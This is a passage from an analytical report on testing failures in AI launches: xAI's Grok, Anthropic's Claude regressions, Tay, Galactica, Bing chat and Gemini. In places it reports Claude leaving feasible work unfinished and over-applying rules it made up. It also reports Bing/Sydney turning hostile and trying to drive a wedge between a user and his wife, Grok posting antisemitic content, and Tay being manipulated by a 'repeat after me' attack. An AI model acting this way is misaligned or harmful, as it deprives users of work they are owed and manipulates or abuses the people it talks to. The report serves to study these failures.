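The weakest part of xAI's account is the claim that Grok was mainly echoing users. The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. By KnowTechie's summary, he objected that Grok sometimes started the hateful content without provocation. Tone-matching doesn't easily explain such replies, though the instruction to offend could have produced some of them. Screenshots can also be misleading,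 because posts to Grok can contain invisible instructions.

Some bad replies may also have appeared before the old instructions took effect. According to Zvi, Grok was claiming that Jewish executives used Hollywood to promote subversive ideas before it praised Hitler. If Grok posted those replies before 11 PM on July 7, the old instructions could not have caused them.

The old instructions therefore probably made Grok much worse, but they may not explain everything users saw that week. xAI has not said what the "significant" improvement Musk announced on July 4 involved, or whether it included retraining.

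### What did xAI test before the July update?

In its July 12 thread, xAI described its usual tests in more detail than before. It first evaluates a new language model by itself, then connects the model to @grok and tests the whole system, including the special prompt and tools. These tests include red teaming and cover the range of people who use X.

Such tests should have had a good chance of finding this fault, because ordinary users encountered it within hours and any realistic sample of X users includes people who post hateful things. But xAI did not say whether it ran the tests on the July 7 update. It presented them as the standard procedure before "releasing changes to @grok", although the steps it described begin with a new model, and this update only changed code.

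There are at least three possible reasons testing did not catch the problem. Engineers may have skipped behavioral tests because they considered the update routine maintenance. They may have tested a copy of Grok that lacked the old instructions, unlike the version users got. Or they may have tested the right system with too few hostile conversations. In the second and third cases, the tests would have been insensitive to the problem. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that someone saw a bad result and released the update anyway.

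xAI said it had since added "pre-release processes", which implies that the earlier ones were inadequate but does not reveal how. US lawmakers wanted to know more. Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asks which checks the company had introduced after May, whether it had followed its normal process for the July 4 update, and whether its evaluations had given any warning. The test records for the July 7 code change would answer the remaining question.

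### Would the May promises have caught the July fault?

xAI's three promises would probably not have caught the July fault before it reached users. xAI had designed two of them to stop an employee from secretly editing the prompt, but the fault came from code that added text to the prompt automatically.

Publishing the prompts did not help because the published text was not the text Grok was using. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find the line about offending politically correct people in the public history. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Automatic updates might still have missed the July fault if they copied only the main prompt file and the old instructions were stored elsewhere in the code.

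Publishing Grok's prompts revealed the deliberate edits. On July 7, hours before the code update, The Verge reported that xAI had told Grok to be more "politically incorrect". But publication didn't oblige xAI to act on people's objections.

A stricter review of prompt changes would have helped only if it covered all code that could affect the prompt. Someone reviewing the July update may have seen a few lines of ordinary code but not the old instructions, which were already in the system. xAI did not describe this update as unauthorized, so the new barriers against rogue employees may not have applied to it, even if they worked.

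Round-the-clock monitoring should have shortened the incident, though it could not have prevented the release. xAI says it noticed the problem "on the morning of July 8". If that means between 6 AM and noon, the fault had been live for 7 to 13 hours, and xAI took another three to nine hours to switch @grok off. That is slow for a team whose job was to respond at any hour. xAI has not said whether the team was fully staffed by July, or whether anyone had the authority to shut down the account overnight.

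A filter on Grok's replies might have stopped the hateful posts, whatever caused them. Messing said he would expect a company to run a hate speech detector on its model's output. On July 8, xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that it previously had no such filter or one that was too weak.

### Grok 4's first week

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, a day after shutting down the public bot. It published no system card with the new model. The company said it had evaluated Grok 4 internally but gave no details, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

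Within a week, xAI had to correct two more faults, which Willison (2025) describes in *xAI*. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about the previous week's incident, and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a subject, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what Musk or xAI had said.

By July 15, xAI had added instructions telling Grok to form its own view and not to rely on outside sources about its identity. xAI soon had to extend the second instruction to cover cases where users explicitly asked Grok to search. The company also removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 4's prompt, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*. The instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased remained.

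Asking Grok 4 for its opinion on a few controversial subjects could easily have shown testers that it looked up Musk's views. Either nobody asked, or nobody examined how the model reached its answers, or xAI did not consider this a problem until outsiders reported it. The surname fault was harder to foresee because the jokes that caused it had existed for only a day when Grok 4 launched. A chatbot that searches the web can give different answers when web content changes, even if the developer has not changed the chatbot.

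### Restrictions and withdrawals in 2026

In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image editing after users had made sexualized images of real people with it. The feature worked as users wanted but harmed the people in the pictures. User ratings would have been an even worse guide than they were for GPT-4o, because the people harmed were not the ones giving the ratings.

The restriction does not reveal whether xAI had no test for this kind of abuse or overruled a warning from its staff.

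A good test would also have to cover every place people can use Grok. That month, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reported on tests of Grok's app, website and X account, using accounts set up as 13- to 17-year-olds. The reviewers tried several modes, including one for children, and tested image and video generation. They noted that the link to X lets generated content spread publicly, which makes a fault there more harmful than the same fault in a private chat.

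xAI withdrew another feature in July 2026. Users discovered that running its programming tool, Grok Build, in a folder could upload everything in that folder to xAI's cloud storage. One reported seeing it upload passwords, security keys, documents and photos, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's code, and Musk promised that the company would delete all the data.

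Willison had seen no official explanation of why the tool did this. If the uploads were a bug, a simple test that monitored network traffic should have revealed them. If xAI intended them, the failure was in the decision to build the tool that way rather than in testing.

### The risk of changing a live service

Editing prompts is attractive because it changes a model's answers quickly and with little effort. The New York Times tested Grok with different versions of its instructions and found that short additions could shift its political answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the test questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

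A prompt edit can be written and released to every user in minutes, and nothing in the process forces staff to test it first. Retraining, by contrast, produces a separate candidate model that they can test before release. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds, yet an edit that small may look too minor to need testing.

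Changing the surrounding code is also risky because the person doing it may not know that it affects the model's instructions. When those instructions change, earlier test results no longer apply. xAI could have tested Grok thoroughly in June and still learned little about how it would behave on July 8 with eleven extra instructions.

One easy precaution is to record the exact text the model receives before and after each code change. In July, comparing the two would have shown the extra instructions immediately, without anyone having to predict their effect on Grok. xAI could then run a fixed set of difficult conversations whenever this text changed. It built something close to such a set after the incident, when it simulated the threads that had gone wrong.

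A staged rollout would have reduced the damage from anything these checks missed. If xAI had applied the July update to 1% of @grok's replies, 16 hours of the fault would have produced about as many bad replies as ten minutes at full scale, assuming steady use:

16.2 hours × 60 × 0.01 ≈ 10 minutes

These precautions do not guarantee a good result, as Anthropic's faulty prompt change of April 2026 shows. They also would not have stopped the edits that made Grok more "politically incorrect", because xAI made those edits deliberately and published them.

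xAI has since set out when it evaluates its most advanced models. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June 30, requires a full assessment of systemic risks at least once a year and says the company may run smaller evaluations when certain events trigger them. Annual assessments may suit dangers that grow as models become more capable. They would not catch a prompt edit that goes live at 3 AM and is gone by the afternoon.

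## How did faulty Claude updates pass Anthropic's tests?

Claude's quality fell in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. Anthropic found three faults behind each decline. Its tests were too weak, or too different from how customers used the product, to catch five of the six. The other was a deliberate tradeoff between speed and quality that Anthropic had measured before accepting it.

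### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips designed by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims to give users the same quality on all of them. It traced the 2025 complaints to the software that directs users' requests to the model and runs it on these chips.

On August 5, this software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up those servers for a coming version that could read a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers misdirected many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

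Some users fared much worse than average because once one of their requests had reached a wrong server, their later messages would probably go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, while others saw nothing unusual.

The second fault corrupted Claude's output. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and choosing one. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that used Google's chips, and those servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense. An answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

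The third fault also affected the choice of the next token. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates, so they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. This bug was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips. It sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens to return completely wrong results.

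Suppose a model gives "Paris" a 95% chance of being the next word after "The capital of France is". If "Paris" drops off the list of candidate words, the model has to pick one of the words that shared the other 5%.

This bug was hard to find because it depended on unrelated details, such as how many requests a chip was processing together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change from that model on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 after users reported similar problems, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug in that model. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly slower.

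### Why the 2025 evaluations missed them

Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A programming benchmark typically checks whether the finished program works. If Claude writes a syntax error, sees the error message and corrects it, the benchmark records a success, but a user has waited longer and may have paid for the extra work.

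Averages also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. The average success rate would then have fallen by:

- 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points when the error affected 0.8% of requests
- 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points when it affected 16%

No ordinary benchmark could detect the first drop, and detecting the second would require a large benchmark. A test would also have to use the same routing as customers' requests, because a prompt sent straight to a correctly configured server could not reveal the error. Anthropic already ran evaluations regularly, but after this episode it promised to run them continuously on the live service.

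Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, thought Anthropic was relying on the wrong kind of test. He was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check a small piece of code in isolation. A unit test could have compared the token shortcut with an exact calculation thousands of times without running Claude. That is a much more direct way to find such a bug than measuring whether Claude has become worse at programming, though the test would have had to include the conditions in which the shortcut failed.

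Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but engineers often could not see the failed conversations they needed to reproduce a bug.

Users had begun complaining in early August, when the routing error was still small. Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, as they became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day a change made the routing error worse, but staff did not immediately connect the increase to the change.

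### A tradeoff that Anthropic judged wrongly

Anthropic's tests did detect the effect of the first 2026 change, which lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4. The company's evaluations had shown that medium effort meant slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. It also let users do more before they reached their usage limits. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News that the new setting was "a sweet spot" for most users.

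Anthropic later called the lower default effort the wrong tradeoff and restored high effort on April 7. Benchmarks can estimate how much a setting reduces quality, but not how much quality customers would give up for a faster answer. To learn that, Anthropic needed to ask customers or try the new default on some of them first.

Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog box and made the setting easier to find, yet most users stayed on medium. People often keep a default because they haven't noticed it, so this was weak evidence that users accepted the change. One user replied to Cherny that they had learned of it only when the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day as a result.

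### A bug that appeared after an hour's break

The second change, on March 26, introduced the bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant the change to make resuming an old session faster and cheaper. Claude Code sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message. To avoid reprocessing it each time, Anthropic keeps a processed copy in temporary storage, called a cache, and deletes the copy after a period of inactivity. A user who returned after more than an hour would therefore have to wait while the servers reprocessed the whole conversation. Removing old reasoning would shorten that wait.

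Because the bug repeated the deletion at every turn, Claude kept only its latest block of reasoning. Suppose that before the user broke for lunch, Claude had worked out that it must not change a file because another program depended on it. After lunch, Claude could still see that it had left the file alone, but not why, so it might change it. The repeated deletions also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

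The bug passed Anthropic's reviews and tests partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, which the company describes as a corner case. Some customers routinely used such sessions. Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

Anthropic's staff also had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because an internal experiment with how the servers queued messages made their version of the product slightly different from the one customers used. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

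A test could have simulated an hour's break, sent three more messages and checked whether Claude's newer reasoning was still there. Someone would have had to think of this test, but it would have run in seconds.

Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic had not simply neglected to use this check, because Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug. Automated review has become more important since then. By October, Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, and the team said that nobody kept a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

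### Length limits that passed weeks of testing

The third change was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told Claude to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a program) and normally no more than 100 in a final answer. The instruction passed the company's tests, and Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

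Engineers investigating the complaints removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran broader evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

One bad result among many evaluations can be chance, but a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. A plausible cause is that 25 words leave a model little room to explain what it is doing between steps, which may help it notice its own mistakes. Anthropic says the limits hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the limits alone might not have shown the full effect.

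### How the faults hid each other

Claude Code customers encountered different faults at different times. Between March 26 and April 7, someone who returned to an old session might have had both the lower default effort and the bug that deleted reasoning. Someone who always started new sessions had only the lower default effort, and someone who had manually set the effort to high might have had neither problem.

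Because the faults overlapped, a customer who had complained throughout could also reasonably conclude that Anthropic had fixed nothing. When Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, the model kept forgetting context in old sessions for three more days. Users then had about a week without any of the three faults before Anthropic introduced the length limits.

Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and its 2025 faults had caused similar confusion. In both cases, engineers were looking for a single cause of the complaints when there were several. A staged rollout helps separate the causes if the company changes one thing at a time and compares users who have the change with users who don't.

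### What happened to the promises of September 2025?

The three main measures Anthropic promised after the first episode did not prevent the second, mainly because the company had designed them to catch server faults.

| Promise in September 2025 | What happened in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Develop evaluations that better separate working from broken versions | The evaluations Anthropic ran on the length limits showed no regression |
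| Run quality evaluations continuously on the live service | The faults were in Claude Code and related products, and programs that connected to the models directly were unaffected |
| Build better tools for investigating users' complaints | Staff began looking into complaints in early March but could not at first reproduce the faults |

Even well-run continuous tests of the live models could have missed the problems, because the models were working properly. The problems came from Claude Code, which was sending the models less of the conversation or different instructions. Tests of Claude Code itself would also have missed the reasoning bug if they always began with a new session.

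Anthropic did not report in April how far it had carried out its earlier promises, so outsiders can't tell whether the better evaluations existed and missed the 3% drop or nobody had applied them to system prompt changes. It did add a test for unexpected characters to its release process after the 2025 output corruption.

The April promises address the 2026 faults more directly. Anthropic promised broader evaluations and slower rollouts, and said more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to keep testing the effect of each line in the system prompt and to restrict instructions written for one model to that model. These measures should catch another fault like the length limits. A bug that appears only after an unusual sequence of events could still get through if no employee or test produces that sequence.

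### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Some users had measured the decline themselves. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions recorded between January 30 and April 1. The findings suggested that Claude had stopped reading code carefully before changing it. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* attributes the same findings to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD.

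| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Most of the fall in reading came before March 4, so the first change Anthropic named cannot have started it. Cherny pointed to an earlier change, made on February 9 with the launch of Opus 4.6, that let the model decide how long to reason in Claude Code. He said Anthropic had evaluated this change carefully, and that the analysis was wrong to treat hidden reasoning as missing, since the company had only stopped displaying it.

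Later, however, Cherny read five conversations submitted by another user. That user had set the effort to high, but Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it made up facts. Cherny suspected that the model was reasoning too little in some turns, and said his team was investigating. Anthropic's postmortem about two weeks later listed three causes, and this was not among them. It may have been a fourth cause, though the same user soon reported that Cherny's suggested workaround had not helped.

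The session analysis has its own weaknesses. It covers one group's projects, Claude itself wrote it, and the developers greatly increased the number of sessions they ran at once during the same period. Files read per edit had also fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first and second weeks, while the developers were still happy with Claude's work, so this measure evidently depends a lot on the task. The rise in interruptions is more persuasive because each interruption was someone stopping Claude to correct it.

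An independent tracker run by MarginLab provided a more controlled comparison by giving Claude Code the same kind of programming tasks every day. In January 2026, it showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month, according to qwesr123 in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*. That was before any of the changes in Anthropic's postmortem. The tracker uses 50 tasks a day, and *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change over a week, or 350 tasks, has to reach about 4.8% to be significant. The tracker therefore had almost no chance of detecting a 3% drop in the four days that the length limits lasted.

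Other outside figures are less useful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. But the older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%, so this is weak evidence of a decline in the spring. The head of another security company, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, far more than Anthropic's 3%. The two figures probably measure different things, since Anthropic's came from one evaluation of one change, while TrustedSec tracked defects, security problems and unfinished tasks in its own work.

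### Did users do the testing?

Customers did much of the testing in both episodes, as Anthropic largely acknowledged. In April it thanked people who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples, saying they had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix" the problems.

Many users were angry that this had taken so long. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) that the postmortem appeared roughly seven weeks after the first faulty change. In the meantime, customers had to work out for themselves whether Claude had become worse or they were using it badly.

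Complaints are still a poor substitute for a test. People notice failures more once they expect them, and they can mistake a harder task for a weaker model. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied making significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A company that treated every wave of complaints as proof would waste a lot of time, but Anthropic twice gave complaints too little weight and waited while real faults continued.

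Some customers suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude on purpose to save computing power. The company admitted that demand had strained its servers, but said it never intentionally degrades its models. Lower reasoning effort uses less computing power, so cost may have made that change more attractive. The reasoning bug is harder to explain as an attempt to save computing power, because it made the servers reprocess conversations they could have read from the cache.

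Anthropic later made such denials harder to believe. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report. The limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic abandoned the practice after two days, and company representative Edwin Arbus later called it a mistake.

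In November, Arbus responded to new complaints that Claude left tasks unfinished. He denied that Anthropic had trained it to sabotage users' work, and suggested that during long tasks Claude sometimes follows rules it made up too strictly. This time, Anthropic had found a similar problem in its tests. In repeated programming tests, its Mythos 5.2 model left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. If this is the problem customers noticed, Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect it, and the company released the model knowing about it.

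### How far does the comparison with GPT-4o hold?

The faults in Claude made it less useful, but neither postmortem reports that they made it behave unsafely. Nobody has described Claude encouraging delusions or dangerous decisions because of a misrouted request. Bad code can still do harm, and TrustedSec's head warned that inexperienced programmers might start using code without noticing its serious defects.

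OpenAI and Anthropic both released changes that had done well in automated tests, and both relied on users to discover the problem. In both cases, a combination of changes caused damage that was hard to predict.

Anthropic's release decisions had less in common with those at OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic does not report that expert testers objected to any of the six changes, whereas OpenAI overruled its testers' warning. Anthropic's changes were also authorized, unlike the xAI edits that bypassed review. Broader testing would probably have stopped the release of the length limits, because Anthropic removed them as soon as a wider set of evaluations showed a drop in performance.

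Users' reactions were also a better guide to faults in Claude than in GPT-4o. People had liked the flattering version of GPT-4o in A/B tests, whereas programmers generally notice when a tool loses track of a task or breaks their code. Anthropic could therefore have learned a lot by rolling out each change more slowly and comparing complaints and interruptions between users with and without it.

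## Did earlier withdrawn launches fail in the same way?

Of four well-known launches that went wrong before 2025, only Microsoft's Bing chat closely resembles the GPT-4o case, because people had complained about its behavior months before the launch. The four launches failed either because users soon created conditions that the company had not tested properly or because the company released a product with a fault it already knew about. None of the companies has said that it cut its tests short.

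| Launch | Time before the company stepped in | What the tests seem to have left out | Testing failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Less than 24 hours | People telling the bot to repeat abuse | Missing |
| Galactica demo, November 2022 | Two days | Members of the public requesting articles on any subject | Unclear, since Meta knew of the main fault |
| Bing chat, February 2023 | Ten days | Conversations of 15 questions or more | Insensitive, and possibly overruled |
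| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Three weeks | Historical prompts | Missing or insensitive |

### Tay and the command to repeat

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on Wednesday, March 23, 2016. Tay used a racial slur and called feminism a "cancer", and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours (Matsakis, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, 2023). By Friday, Microsoft had apologized for the bot's "offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016).

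In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), its head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the team had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before releasing it. Lee said they had prepared for many kinds of abuse but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". According to the Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), people tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay, and it repeated whatever came next.

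Microsoft seems not to have tested for this. A tester could have exposed the problem in a minute by typing that phrase followed by an insult, but someone first had to think like a person who wanted to embarrass Microsoft. Repeating an insult did more harm than it would have in a private chat because Tay did it in public under Microsoft's name.

Microsoft also had a reason to feel confident about Tay, because it had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. An essay from Santa Clara University cites a report that millions of young people there exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day. But Microsoft could not infer from that success how strangers on Twitter would treat Tay.

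Microsoft accidentally re-released Tay on March 30 while testing it, and the bot posted some tweets about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. This failure differed from the one a week earlier because Microsoft had not decided to release the version it was testing. Microsoft never deliberately relaunched Tay.

### Galactica's invented science

Meta's Galactica was a language model for scientists, trained on 48 million papers and other scientific texts. Meta opened a public demo on November 15, 2022, and took it down two days later, although most accounts give three days.

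Users had found that the demo wrote convincing nonsense. Vice describes authoritative-sounding articles with no research behind them, and citations that credited real scientists with nonexistent papers. Matsakis mentions a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. The demo also returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters, so it did not help with legitimate questions about those subjects.

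Meta knew that the model could make things up. Its model card, a short technical description (Meta AI, 2022), warns that the models often hallucinate and names researchers as the main intended users. It also reports results on scientific benchmarks and on tests for toxic language and stereotypes. Benchmark questions usually have known answers, but a visitor to the demo could ask for an encyclopedia article on anything and might not be able to tell whether it was true.

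Meta therefore knew about the hallucination before launch and decided that a warning was enough. That resembles overruling a test result, but there is no evidence that anyone at Meta argued against the demo. The filters may have been a separate testing failure. Trying them on a list of ordinary research topics would have shown that they blocked too much, and Meta has not said whether it did this.

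*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) quotes the team's statement that it had "paused the demo for now". The demo, which had given the public an easy way to use Galactica, did not return. The model remained available to the people it was meant for, and ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, notes that anyone could still use the code.

### Bing chat and long conversations

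On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot and gave access to people from a waiting list. The chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Of the four launches, this is the one where the company has described the most testing.

According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company began red teaming GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022. A team of experts then attacked the chatbot itself in several rounds, and other testers used it without hostile intent to look for weaknesses. Microsoft also built an automated test for harmful content, which worked as follows:

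1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful replies.
2. A second chatbot played the user, following a template, and talked to Bing.
3. GPT-4 labeled the resulting conversations, using guidelines adapted from those that expert linguists use.
4. Staff compared GPT-4's labels with human ones and revised the guidelines until the two largely agreed.
5. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content.

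Microsoft published this description in April, so some of the work may date from after the launch. It also has not said how long the simulated conversations were, and conversation length turned out to matter a great deal.

In long conversations, Bing could become hostile or infatuated. It told Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien that he was ugly and compared him to Hitler. It told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it was called Sydney, that it loved him, and that he did not really love his wife. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, Bing gave sensible advice and then went back to declaring its love, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023).

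A week after launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* said that Bing could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Since Bing sent the recent conversation back to the model with every new message, a strange exchange could make the next reply stranger, much as hostile threads did with Grok in July 2025. Microsoft also reported that 71% of ratings on Bing's AI-powered answers were positive, but that figure is very weak evidence about the small share of conversations that went badly.

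Microsoft did not withdraw Bing chat. It limited the length of conversations instead, and then gradually relaxed the limits.

| From | Questions per conversation | Questions per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2023 | No limit | No limit |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

The June figures come from Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Such a limit treats the symptom, but it was quick to apply and most people hardly noticed it. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five questions, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

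### The warnings from India

A user had reported this behavior before the launch. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India and, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago*, in Indonesia. On November 23, 2022, the user complained on a Microsoft forum that it was rude. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that it had called one person "desperate or delusional" and said, "I am perfect and superior." It told another that she was "irrelevant and doomed". The customer service representative who replied did not seem to understand the complaint.

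Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, at first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the complaint, but his correction makes it more believable.

The kind of failure is less clear. If nobody responsible for Bing read the forum, the trial had found the fault but Microsoft missed it. However, The Star reports that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies, in which case some staff knew of the problem and the company launched before solving it. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" replies. Microsoft would then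 have overruled a warning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Microsoft may have bypassed a review as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new Bing in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Kokotajlo, who had heard this from others, also said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after learning that Bing was acting strangely. In the same article, which the NZ Herald reprinted in 2024, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. But Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam.

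The rude replies that drew complaints may not have come from GPT-4. Microsoft had said that its Indian trials, which began in late 2020, used "earlier models", and no published record shows which model produced the replies. If it was an older one, they were a weaker warning about the GPT-4 version.

### Could only the public have found the fault?

Microsoft argued that it could not have found Bing's fault by itself. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticizes that remark. Microsoft also wrote in a post, *The new Bing and Edge*, that such long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Lee had made a similar point about Tay in 2016.

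Microsoft had built a search tool, but people used it for entertainment, in some cases for two hours at a stretch. Staff who know what a product is for tend to use it that way. A large public can also be more inventive than any red team. And some online material doesn't exist before release, such as the jokes about MechaHitler that Grok 4 found when it searched for its own surname.

But the argument is weak for this fault. People in an earlier, smaller trial seem to have run into much the same behavior. Testers could also have held long conversations without predicting what users would say, and a few dozen of these would probably have revealed more than thousands of ordinary ones.

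Mehdi called the bad conversations "a handful of examples" among a million testers. Most testers never had a conversation long enough to show the fault, so the failure rate should be calculated only among those who did. If each tester had held one conversation, about 1% of the conversations, or 10,000, would have had 50 or more messages. There may also have been more bad conversations than the handful that newspapers reported.

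Even when public use is the only way to find a fault, a small trial is easier to justify than a large one. Microsoft used a waiting list, which was more cautious than OpenAI's two-day rollout of the GPT-4o update to everyone, but it still gave more than a million people in 169 countries access within about two weeks. Mims (2023) called those people "the test subjects" in a column about this kind of public experiment.

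Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors, but he thought Microsoft's release was irresponsible given how many people Bing would reach. Microsoft allowed long conversations first and imposed the five-question limit later. It could have kept its public trial but started with the limit, raising it as longer conversations proved safe.

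### Gemini's diverse history

On February 1, 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon found that it misrepresented the ethnicity of people in historical scenes, for example by showing Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

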